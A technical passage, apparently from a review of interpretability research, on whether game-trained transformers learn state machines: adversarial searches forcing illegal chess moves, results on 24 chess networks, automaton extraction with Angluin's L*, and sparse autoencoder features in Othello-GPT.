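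These results matter little for a single board game. Gold's proof concerns a learner that must be able to identify every language of this kind, including infinite ones. Othello has a finite number of games, so a learner could in principle identify it by seeing them all. The practical reasons for testing soundness are better. The test doesn't penalise a network trained on human games for failing to predict terrible legal moves. It also needs no probability threshold, whereas Vafa and colleagues' compression scores can change completely depending on the threshold.

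### An opponent that plays only legal moves

The program plays White. At each turn it considers every legal move a after the current prefix s and plays the one with the highest score f(sa). The network then replies with its top-ranked move. The attack succeeds if that reply breaks the rules while the game is still going. There are five ways of choosing White's move:

- Illegal-move search plays the move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.
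- The board attack plays the move after which a probe's reading of the board is most wrong.
- The least likely move is the legal move that the network ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours of the previous section.
- The random move is any legal move.
- The most likely move is the legal move that the network itself ranks highest.

The last two serve as baselines. Illegal-move search is the strongest of the five, and its score is

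f(sa) = max M(a′ | sa), taken over all a′ ∉ W(sa),

where M(a′ | sa) is the probability that the network gives to reply a′. The program looks only one reply ahead.

Suppose a game opens with "e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8 g1f3 g8f6 f1c4 f8c5". Both kings have moved and returned to their starting squares, so neither player may castle. The program tries each of White's legal moves. Say that after d2d3, the network gives the illegal castling move e8g8 a probability of 40%, more than it gives any illegal reply after any other White move. The program therefore plays d2d3. If every legal reply has a probability below 40%, the network castles and the attack succeeds.

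That single game would prove that the network is not sound, and anyone with a chess program could confirm it. But it would be little evidence of how often the network fails in ordinary play. The same opening without the four king moves leads to the same board, where castling is legal and sensible. If one human game in a million contains such king moves, this error would affect only about that fraction of games.

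A failed search doesn't prove that the network never plays an illegal move, because the program can overlook errors. After d2d3, the network might give castling, which is illegal, 40% and a legal reply 45%, so it would play the legal reply. After h2h3, it might give an illegal reply 30% and every legal reply less, so it would play the illegal one. The program would still choose d2d3, because 40% is more than 30%, and would miss the error after h2h3.

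The search also controls only White's moves, so it can reach only prefixes that the network's replies allow. For example, an opponent who moves first from the empty grid can't force an error from the model of the nine-state game that never repeats the column just played. But if the game starts from "1, 1" and the opponent plays 2, the model plays column 1, which is full. The choice of openings therefore affects what the search can find.

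### Soundness as a matter of degree

*Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (Laufer and Kleinberg, 2025) offers a graded alternative. In its definition, a language model (ε, δ)-matches a state machine if the model's behaviour differs by at most ε after any two prefixes that reach the same state. The model must also separate prefixes that reach different states, so that its probabilities for the continuations the machine treats differently diverge by at least δ. Laufer and Kleinberg call their measure of this second property Myhill–Nerode Divergence and test the approach on transformers trained on artificial languages.

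This definition handles small differences in probability better than a threshold does. If a weak move's probability is just above 1% after one move order and just below 1% after another, the network can still meet the definition with a small ε.

A network can also be sound without matching the machine, or match it without being sound. A network whose replies are always legal but depend on the move order is sound, yet it fails to match unless ε is large. A chess network might instead give 60% of its probability to "a1a1" after every prefix and divide the rest correctly among the legal moves. Its top choice is always illegal, but it treats equal states alike and still separates different ones, so it could match for a moderate δ. Researchers need the search to find out whether a network ever breaks the rules, and something like the divergence to measure how closely it follows the machine.

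### Twenty-four chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with the GPT-2 design, using six training sets. Each network has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The researchers removed all games longer than 150 half-moves. The networks receive each move's start and end squares as separate symbols, and a special symbol marks the end of a game.

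For each training set, they trained one network with each of four objectives. The first is ordinary next-token prediction. The second replaces the move played with a uniform target distribution, first over the squares that hold a movable piece and then, given the start square, over the squares that piece can legally reach. This objective gives the network the list of legal moves during training, which ordinary game records don't. The other two objectives add a linear board probe to the last layer and train it together with the network.

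Each network then played against each strategy from 1,000 different openings of ten half-moves, taken from its own training games. The openings had to vary because a network that always plays its top-ranked move repeats the same game from the same opening, unless the opponent moves at random.

On unseen test games, the networks trained on the three largest sets chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The next-token network trained on 10 million random games scored 99.86%, but illegal-move search forced it into an illegal move from 97.2% of the openings. Those attacks lasted about 51 half-moves on average, or about 26 replies by the network. If errors occurred independently at the ordinary rate of 0.14% per reply, about 4% of the games would have contained one.

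However, "broke" covers several kinds of failure. The table splits the results for the networks trained on 10 million random games, as percentages of openings. The last column shows the percentage left after subtracting the two kinds of failure that the paper counts.

| Training objective | White's strategy | Any failure | Illegal move | False end of game | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Illegal-move search | 97.2 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 2.5 |
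| Next token | Board attack | 54.1 | 13.4 | 38.2 | 2.5 |
| Next token | Least likely move | 51.6 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 22.3 |
| Next token | Random move | 67.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 41.6 |
| Next token | Most likely move | 17.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Legal moves | Illegal-move search | 99.2 | 50.7 | 33.1 | 15.4 |
| Legal moves | Board attack | 81.1 | 14.8 | 19.9 | 46.4 |
| Legal moves | Least likely move | 90.2 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 58.6 |
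| Legal moves | Random move | 87.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 75.6 |
| Legal moves | Most likely move | 90.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 57.1 |

In more than half of the successes against the next-token network, the network ended the game although a legal move remained. That also violates the rules, but describing the result as "97.2% illegal moves" would be wrong. The remaining failures are probably malformed output such as "e8q", which the paper lists as a separate type of error.

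The breakdown changes some of the comparisons. Playing the least likely move looks no better than playing at random when all failures are counted, but it forced an illegal move almost three times as often against the next-token network. The breakdown also shows the benefit of more data. With 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, illegal-move search forced an illegal move from a next-token network in 84.2%, 69.5% and 44.5% of openings, while the overall success rate hardly changed (99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2%).

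Most of the illegal moves used one of the network's own pieces that was blocked or pinned, or were more complicated mistakes such as moving the king next to the enemy king. These errors can come from a wrong board or from a faulty rule for reading legal moves off a correct one. Attempts to move a missing piece or one of the opponent's, which would be clear signs of a wrong board, were less common. Networks trained on random games mainly got king moves wrong, perhaps because a king's legal moves depend on every enemy piece that might attack the square it moves to.

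The networks remained vulnerable when they sampled each symbol from the four most probable ones. Against the same next-token network, illegal-move search still succeeded in 95.8% of games, and the success rate of playing the least likely move rose from 51.6% to 94.4%.

### Games longer than any in training

The large "other" column comes mostly from games that approached the training limit of 150 half-moves. Against random moves, the network trained on legal-move distributions lasted an average of 131 half-moves after the ten-half-move opening, or 141 in total. Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond the limit. They conclude that these networks do not use an abstract board that is independent of game length.

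One simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in its input, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. Even a network that tracked the board perfectly through half-move 150 would receive an untrained vector at the next one. Another is that every training game ends by half-move 150, so a perfect predictor of those games would always predict the end-of-game symbol at that point, whatever was on the board. The filter must also have removed many random games, since those in the benchmark of Walker and Lyons average 328 half-moves.

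A second set of 24 networks supports the first explanation. These use the LLaMA design, which encodes the distance between symbols instead of giving each place its own vector. Some of them, especially those trained on legal-move distributions, could still predict legal moves after half-move 150, although the limit strongly affected their failures. They were no sounder overall. Most of their errors came before half-move 150, and illegal-move search forced an illegal move from 97.9% of openings in the next-token network trained on 10 million random games. The collapse after half-move 150 violates the range condition, because legal games can be longer, but it is poor evidence about how a network represents the board in shorter games.

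### The Lichess network after random openings

The GPT-2 network trained on 16 million Lichess games with next-token prediction seemed far more reliable. Random moves led it to play an illegal move from only 10.7% of openings, and illegal-move search did so from about 38%. A variant of the search that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of using only the largest, succeeded from 48.1%, so the 38% figure partly reflects the weakness of the original search.

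Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network avoids illegal moves by leading games back to familiar positions. It concentrates its probability on a few good moves, which tend to produce the kinds of game that people play. Balogh and Jelasity therefore started it from random legal openings that are not in the training set. The table gives the percentage of games in which the network failed.

| Opening | Illegal-move search | Random move | Most likely move |
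|---|---|---|---|
| 10 half-moves from training games | about 38 | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| 20 random half-moves | 66.7 | 24.4 | 20.3 |
| 40 random half-moves | 78.5 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| 60 random half-moves | 86.4 | 49.5 | 35.1 |

The random openings are also longer than the original ones and are not compared with human openings of 20, 40 or 60 half-moves, so part of the increase might come from starting later in the game. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the rate rises so much between 10 and 20 half-moves. The result agrees with the drop Walker and Lyons found when they took networks trained on states from human games and tested them on random games.

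The network probably also failed in fewer games because it plays well. Its games against random moves lasted only 50 half-moves on average after the opening, and nearly 90% of them contained no failure, so most must have ended legally, presumably because the network checkmated its opponent. A network that wins quickly has fewer opportunities to make an illegal move than one that plays at random until half-move 150. Comparing failures per reply would remove this advantage.

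In the last column, false endings account for 21.2 percentage points of the 28.7% of failures from familiar openings. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns. The network may therefore be correctly predicting that the players will stop, but the test counts this as a violation.

### The probed board and the predicted move

These networks can also be used to compare the board that a probe decodes with the move that the network plays. For the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, a probe trained afterwards got 95.5% of squares right. Its accuracy was 88.1% on squares that were occupied or that it labelled as occupied. A probe trained together with the network got nearly every square right in test games.

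That nearly perfect board did not help. Illegal-move search broke the jointly trained network from 97.6% of openings, compared with 97.2% without the probe, and forced an illegal move from 45.2%, compared with 44.5%. This is to be expected, because after the last layer the network only takes weighted sums to score its next symbol. Whether a bishop can reach b5 depends on several squares all being empty at once, which a weighted sum of square contents can't express in general. If the board first becomes readable at the last layer, the network has no layers left to work out the legal moves from it.

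The board attack made the probes misread more squares, but it was weak at making the networks fail. Against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, it caused fewer failures than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence of a weak causal link between the probed board and the chosen move. The counts of illegal moves somewhat weaken that conclusion, because the board attack forced more of them than random play did in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. The differences were often small, however, and illegal-move search forced far more.

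Among the illegal moves that the board attack forced from networks trained on the three largest sets, only 2.3% to 19.3% were legal on the board that the probe decoded at that point. (The paper's caption defines the ratio this way and its main text defines it the opposite way, but only the caption fits the paper's conclusion.) Most of the moves were therefore illegal even on the decoded board, which breaks the output condition for that decoder.

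For networks trained on 500,000 games, the share was much higher, between 25.8% and 57.5%. Many of their mistakes would have been correct moves on the misread board, as expected if the probe had found a board that the network uses. Without an estimate of how often this would happen by chance, the figure isn't enough to establish that the network uses that board.

The last piece of evidence compares the gradients of the probe's loss and the network's own loss. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the last layer's vector would most increase that loss. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the vector.

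Nearly perpendicular gradients would be weak evidence if they came only from next-token networks. In a random game, the next-token loss depends heavily on which legal move the program picked, so its gradient mostly points away from that move even in a network that represents the board perfectly. The networks trained on legal-move distributions don't have this problem, and their gradients were just as close to perpendicular. But an average near zero can also result from gradients that align in some positions and oppose each other in others.

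These experiments examine only the last layer, and none of them edits an activation. The successful edits described earlier mostly worked in the middle layers and failed in the last ones. A network could compute a board in its middle layers, derive its moves from that board, and leave an unused copy in the last layer. The experiments show that the last-layer board poorly predicts the network's mistakes, but they don't establish the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that the extracted boards "have no causal role" in most of the models.

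Editing the middle layers of these networks just before a forced error would test the stronger claim. If correcting the board there also corrected the move, the error would have come from the board. Otherwise, it would have come from the rule that turns the board into moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) have published all 48 networks and the 24 separately trained probes in *chess-models*, so other researchers can run this test.

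### The same search on Othello

None of the Othello studies discussed here runs such a search. Cao and colleagues put illegal moves into the input instead of using legal moves to make the network produce an illegal one. They leave for later work whether pushing the activations in some direction would make the network break a particular rule.

Othello would give cleaner results than chess. In Othello-GPT, each move is one symbol and no symbol marks the end of a game, so every failure would be a move to an illegal square, never a false ending or a half-written move. No game could run past the training length either. Each position has about ten legal moves, so each turn of the search would need only about ten runs of the network.

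Late positions with only one legal move are a promising place to start, because the network must rank that one square above all the others. He and colleagues suggest that old boards sometimes override newer ones, so the program could also prefer moves that flip the same discs repeatedly. Walker and Lyons propose similar tests for chess, aimed at castling, en passant and promotion.

So far, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random play has been tested only against the detour test's random and least-likely moves, which rarely made it fail. Against the chess network trained on 10 million random games, illegal-move search forced an illegal move far more often than random or least-likely moves did. The detour results therefore don't show how well Othello-GPT would handle moves chosen to expose its mistakes.

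## Extracting states without labels

The probes, edits and searches described so far start from the rules of the game, so they can only confirm that a network contains a state machine the researcher has already written down. They can also miss the variables the network uses, as the cell-by-cell probes did on Sudoku.

Without labels, an extraction method has to build the states from the network's outputs and activations alone. Automaton learning queries the network and builds a complete table of states and transitions. Sparse autoencoders are used to search the activations for separate state variables, but they don't extract the transitions.

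### Angluin's algorithm on the nine-state game

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a state machine by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given list of moves is legal. An equivalence query proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a list of moves that the proposed machine classifies wrongly. Learning is much easier when the algorithm can choose its questions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard in general, while L* takes time polynomial in the number of states.

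L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a suffix (a list of further moves), and each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is legal. Prefixes with identical rows count as one state until a new suffix gives them different results. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence tested on a short list of continuations instead of all possible ones. The algorithm builds a candidate machine once every one-move extension of a listed prefix matches a row already in the table, and prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same move is added to each.

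On the game with two columns of height two, a version that adds one suffix per counterexample runs as follows:

1. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The lists "1" and "2" are legal too, so all rows are the same, and L* proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything.
2. The teacher returns 111, which puts three discs in column 1. L* adds the suffix 11, which separates the prefix "1" from the empty one. The new two-state machine still accepts everything, so the teacher returns 111 again, and L* adds the suffix 1.
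3. The machine now has four states: no discs, one disc or two discs in column 1, and the reject state. It tracks column 1 perfectly and ignores column 2.
4. The teacher returns 222 twice. The suffix 22 raises the number of states to seven, and the suffix 2 raises it to ten. The teacher accepts this machine.

| Prefix | State | Empty suffix | 1 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
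| 1 | (1, 0) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 11 | (2, 0) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 12 | (1, 1) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 112 | (2, 1) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 22 | (0, 2) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 122 | (1, 2) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 1122 | (2, 2) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 111 | reject | no | no | no | no | no |

All ten rows differ. The empty suffix is needed only to separate the last two, because a full grid allows no further moves but is still legal. The algorithm had no information about columns and no instruction to count discs, yet the suffix 1 tests whether column 1 has room for one more disc, and 11 tests whether it has room for two.

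### Recurrent networks as teachers

A researcher can answer membership queries directly by feeding the list to the trained network. Equivalence queries are harder because no one can compare a network with a machine on every possible input. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates the answer with a second, cruder machine built from the network's activations.

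The extraction program divides the space of activation vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, starting with a single region. It then explores this crude machine and the machine proposed by L* side by side. Any input on which the network and the L* machine give different outputs is a counterexample. If one region corresponds to two different L* states, some suffix should separate them, so the program runs the network on the prefixes that led to those states, each followed by that suffix. Either the L* machine is wrong, which gives a counterexample, or the region is too coarse and a small classifier splits it.

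Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement, so the network's behaviour justifies every state in the result. But the search can end too early, because the two machines can agree even when neither matches the network.

Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine, with at most five states, for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. They also trained networks on 54 randomly generated machines, and in 36 cases the extraction recovered exactly the target language. An older method that cuts every dimension of the activations in half often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

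The method also exposed networks that had learned the wrong language. One network classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction found several such errors within seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. But L* does not tolerate noise, and each irregularity in a network's behaviour can add states. The machine extracted from the email network reached 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

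### Two methods for transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a state from one symbol to the next, so it isn't obvious what to divide into regions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first train a recurrent network to reproduce both the transformer's answers and its final activation vector for each string. They then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

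Zhang and colleagues tested 16 languages, including the seven standard ones, bracket languages with limited nesting, and binary numbers divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5. The transformers learned 11 of these, and for those the extracted machine agreed with the transformer on 95% to 100% of strings. For four of the other five, agreement was between 69% and 76%. The researchers report that machines extracted for languages the transformer had failed to learn could grow to about 30 states, while the true machines typically have fewer than ten.

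Adriaensen and Maene object that this procedure extracts the imitator's state machine. The regions divide the imitator's activations, so the states need not correspond to anything in the transformer.

The results for parity, the fifth unlearned language, support them. The imitator agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, while the machine extracted from the imitator agreed on 99.6%. If both figures refer to the same strings, the machine can match the imitator on at most about 50.3% of them, so it describes the imitator poorly. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, which a trivial machine could copy. Training the imitator on the activation vectors raised agreement on another language from 51% to 76%, but two networks can end with similar vectors and compute them differently.

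Adriaensen and Maene query the transformer directly and divide the activations just before its output step into regions. They also extend L* to Moore machines, in which each state has a label instead of accept or reject. For a game, the label could be the set of legal next moves. In the nine-state game, the empty suffix and the suffixes 1 and 2 would then be enough to tell all nine states apart.

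They trained one-layer transformers to predict the current state on strings of 32 symbols, then tested them on the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols. The table shows averages over three runs per language.

| Language | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer | Target machine recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
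| Strip of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Strip of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

On a strip, the two symbols mean a step left or right, and a step beyond the edge has no effect. These languages are the closest of the seven to a board game.

The parity row shows that an extraction can recover the right machine even when the transformer clearly fails the range condition. Two of the three extractions found the exact target, although the transformers were no better than chance on long strings. The search for counterexamples had mainly covered short strings, where the transformers were still right.

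A network can also fail to learn a state because its training data never reaches it. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on accepted strings only, those for "only 1s" and "starts with 1" never learned the reject state, because no prefix of an accepted string leads there. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on every test string but never matched the target machine. Othello-GPT's training games are all legal, so training doesn't constrain its predictions after an illegal move either. For membership queries, a researcher could count a list of moves as illegal as soon as one move's probability falls below 1% and ignore the network's later predictions.

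More recent work has mostly applied automaton learning to other kinds of data. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, apply an extended L* to recordings of robots. They group camera images and joint positions into symbols, encode each history with a recurrent network, and treat histories with similar encodings as one state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small machines from logs of language-model agents in milliseconds by recording which step directly follows which. Such a machine can predict an agent's next step, but a record that C5 often follows D3 would not determine what is on an Othello board. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes machines with numerical weights as a model of networks that generate sequences at random. Weights would suit Othello-GPT, which outputs a probability for every square.

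### A table of states and a list of variables

A grid of seven columns with six places each has 7⁷ = 823,543 states, since each column can hold zero to six discs. L* needs a row for each state, a row for the reject state, and rows for all one-move extensions of these rows. With 43 suffixes, the table would have about 248 million cells.

Yet only 42 of those suffixes are needed to tell the 823,543 states apart. Each one drops one to six discs into a single column. The 43rd, the empty suffix, separates the full grid from the reject state. Each answer is a yes-or-no state variable, such as whether column 3 has room for at least four more discs. The update rules for these variables are short, since a disc in column 3 lowers the room there by one and doesn't change the other columns. A list of variables stores only the seven counts, instead of a separate entry for every combination of them as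 in the table.

Othello has far too many positions for such a table, and L* would also add extra states to reproduce Othello-GPT's occasional errors. The factored machine described earlier avoids the table, but L* cannot discover the variables that machine needs. The suffixes happened to be good variables in the stacking game because the columns don't affect one another. In Othello, the legality of a single move can depend on discs along eight lines, so the answer for one suffix combines information about many squares. Researchers have therefore looked for the variables in the activations.

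### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form,

h = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dh + c.

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Researchers hope that some features will be state variables, such as one that is active exactly when C4 is "mine".

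In the first result on Othello, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report*, used an autoencoder and found only nine of 180 board-state features (180 matches three possible contents for each of the 60 playable squares). Linear probes recover nearly all of that information from Othello-GPT, so the autoencoder failed to isolate facts that were easy to decode.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* turned this kind of comparison into standard scores. The first, coverage, uses 192 facts (64 squares with three possible contents each):

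coverage = max over τ of (1/192) Σ_g max_i F1(feature i above τ, g).

The score uses the feature that best predicts each fact g and averages the results over all facts. The threshold τ is a fraction of each feature's highest activity and is the same for all facts. A fact split across several features scores badly, even if those features together determine it. The second score, board reconstruction, therefore measures how well the active features jointly reproduce the board.

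Cao and colleagues used these scores to compare eight kinds of autoencoder, five of them released with *Measuring Progress*, on the random-play version of Othello-GPT. Each had 8,192 features. The reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the best one recovers most of the board, but the result depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. These figures are not the highest that each type can reach, because they chose versions with a similar number of features active at once, about 219 on average.

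Even the best of these autoencoders does not produce a compact list of state variables. In any position, exactly 64 of the 192 facts are true, one for each square, but the autoencoders use more than three times as many active features. Researchers also use labels to compute the scores. Without the rules, a researcher would have 8,192 unnamed features and would still have to work out which describe the board.

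A fixed list of facts can also leave out useful ones. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, found autoencoder features for disc stability. Stability is not one of the 192 facts, so a feature that tracked it perfectly would add little to the coverage score.

### Putting the features into words

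In a UCLA master's thesis, Zhang tries to describe every feature with a Boolean rule. The network is a six-layer transformer trained on 5.7 million random games on a six-by-six board. Zhang took its top n moves in each position, where n is the number of legal moves, and 99.62% of them were legal. For each layer, Zhang trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output and a transcoder that replaces its feed-forward step with sparse features. Inserting any one of these twelve into the network lowered the share of legal moves by at most 0.33 percentage points.

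For each feature, Zhang then fitted a decision tree that uses about 700 hand-made descriptions of the position and recent moves to predict when the feature is active. The table shows the percentage of analysed features whose tree meets a strict or a looser standard.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 above 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
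| 1 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 10.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

The fall from the first layer to the last, which the thesis emphasises, depends on the strict standard. At 0.90, the share for autoencoders rises until the third layer and drops clearly only in the sixth. Trees in the late layers are also often deep, so a high score there doesn't guarantee a rule a person can follow.

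Many of the cleanest features have rules such as "the sequence does not contain position 27". In Othello, a playable square is missing from the move sequence exactly when it is empty, so these features are state variables for occupancy, although the thesis treats them as facts about the move history. Piece colour seems harder to isolate. One feature in the fifth layer's transcoder matches the rule "position 8 is the opponent's piece" with an F1 of 0.959, but Zhang describes such a simple rule as rare at that depth. Yet a linear probe is most accurate after the same layer, where it reads 98.0% of squares correctly.

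More flexible classifiers helped little. For 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a forest of 100 trees reached an F1 of 0.90. Zhang concludes that the list of descriptions is too limited for those features. Choosing variables in advance is therefore still a problem, but it arises later in the process.

Six experiments on a single game test whether the network uses the features. In one, Zhang switched off nine features in the fifth layer that indicated an opposing disc on square 8. The probability of the one move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while switching off an unrelated feature had no effect. But the probability of the moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the features affect how the network represents the square without fully determining it. Two of the other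 experiments are harder to interpret because the network gave illegal moves at least 20% of the probability before any edit, far more than its overall accuracy would suggest.

The thesis counts how many features have a rule rather than how many facts about the board are represented by a feature, so its percentages can't be compared with nine out of 180 or with a reconstruction score. Even a full set of features would not be a state machine, because it would still lack an update rule for each variable.

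### Scoring an extraction against a known game

An extraction can fail because the method misread the network or because the network never learned the language. With a board game, researchers can tell which happened by comparing the extracted machine separately with the network and with the rules. On parity, the extracted machine matched the rules well in two of three runs but matched the network very poorly.

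The extracted and true machines should be compared as wholes, because machines of similar size can differ in structure. For the model of the nine-state game that never plays the same column twice in a row, L* would produce eight states and a reject state, only one fewer than the true machine has. But it would put the prefixes "1, 2" and "2, 1" in different states, although they lead to the same state in the game. This is a failure of compression that can't be seen from the number of states.

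Known transpositions could also test unlabelled features. A variable of the smallest machine must have the same value after every move order that leads to the same state. A feature for "27 is empty" would pass, while a feature for the latest move would fail whenever the two orders end with different moves. The test requires only pairs of prefixes that are equivalent according to the game program, not a list of board facts.

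Three columns of height three would be a manageable first game. It has 64 states and a reject state, several times as many as the machines recovered from transformers so far, and L* could separate them with ten suffixes. The nine non-empty suffixes also give nine yes-or-no facts for scoring a sparse autoencoder trained on the same network. None of the automaton-learning studies described here has tried a board game of even this size, and the closest is the strip of three squares.
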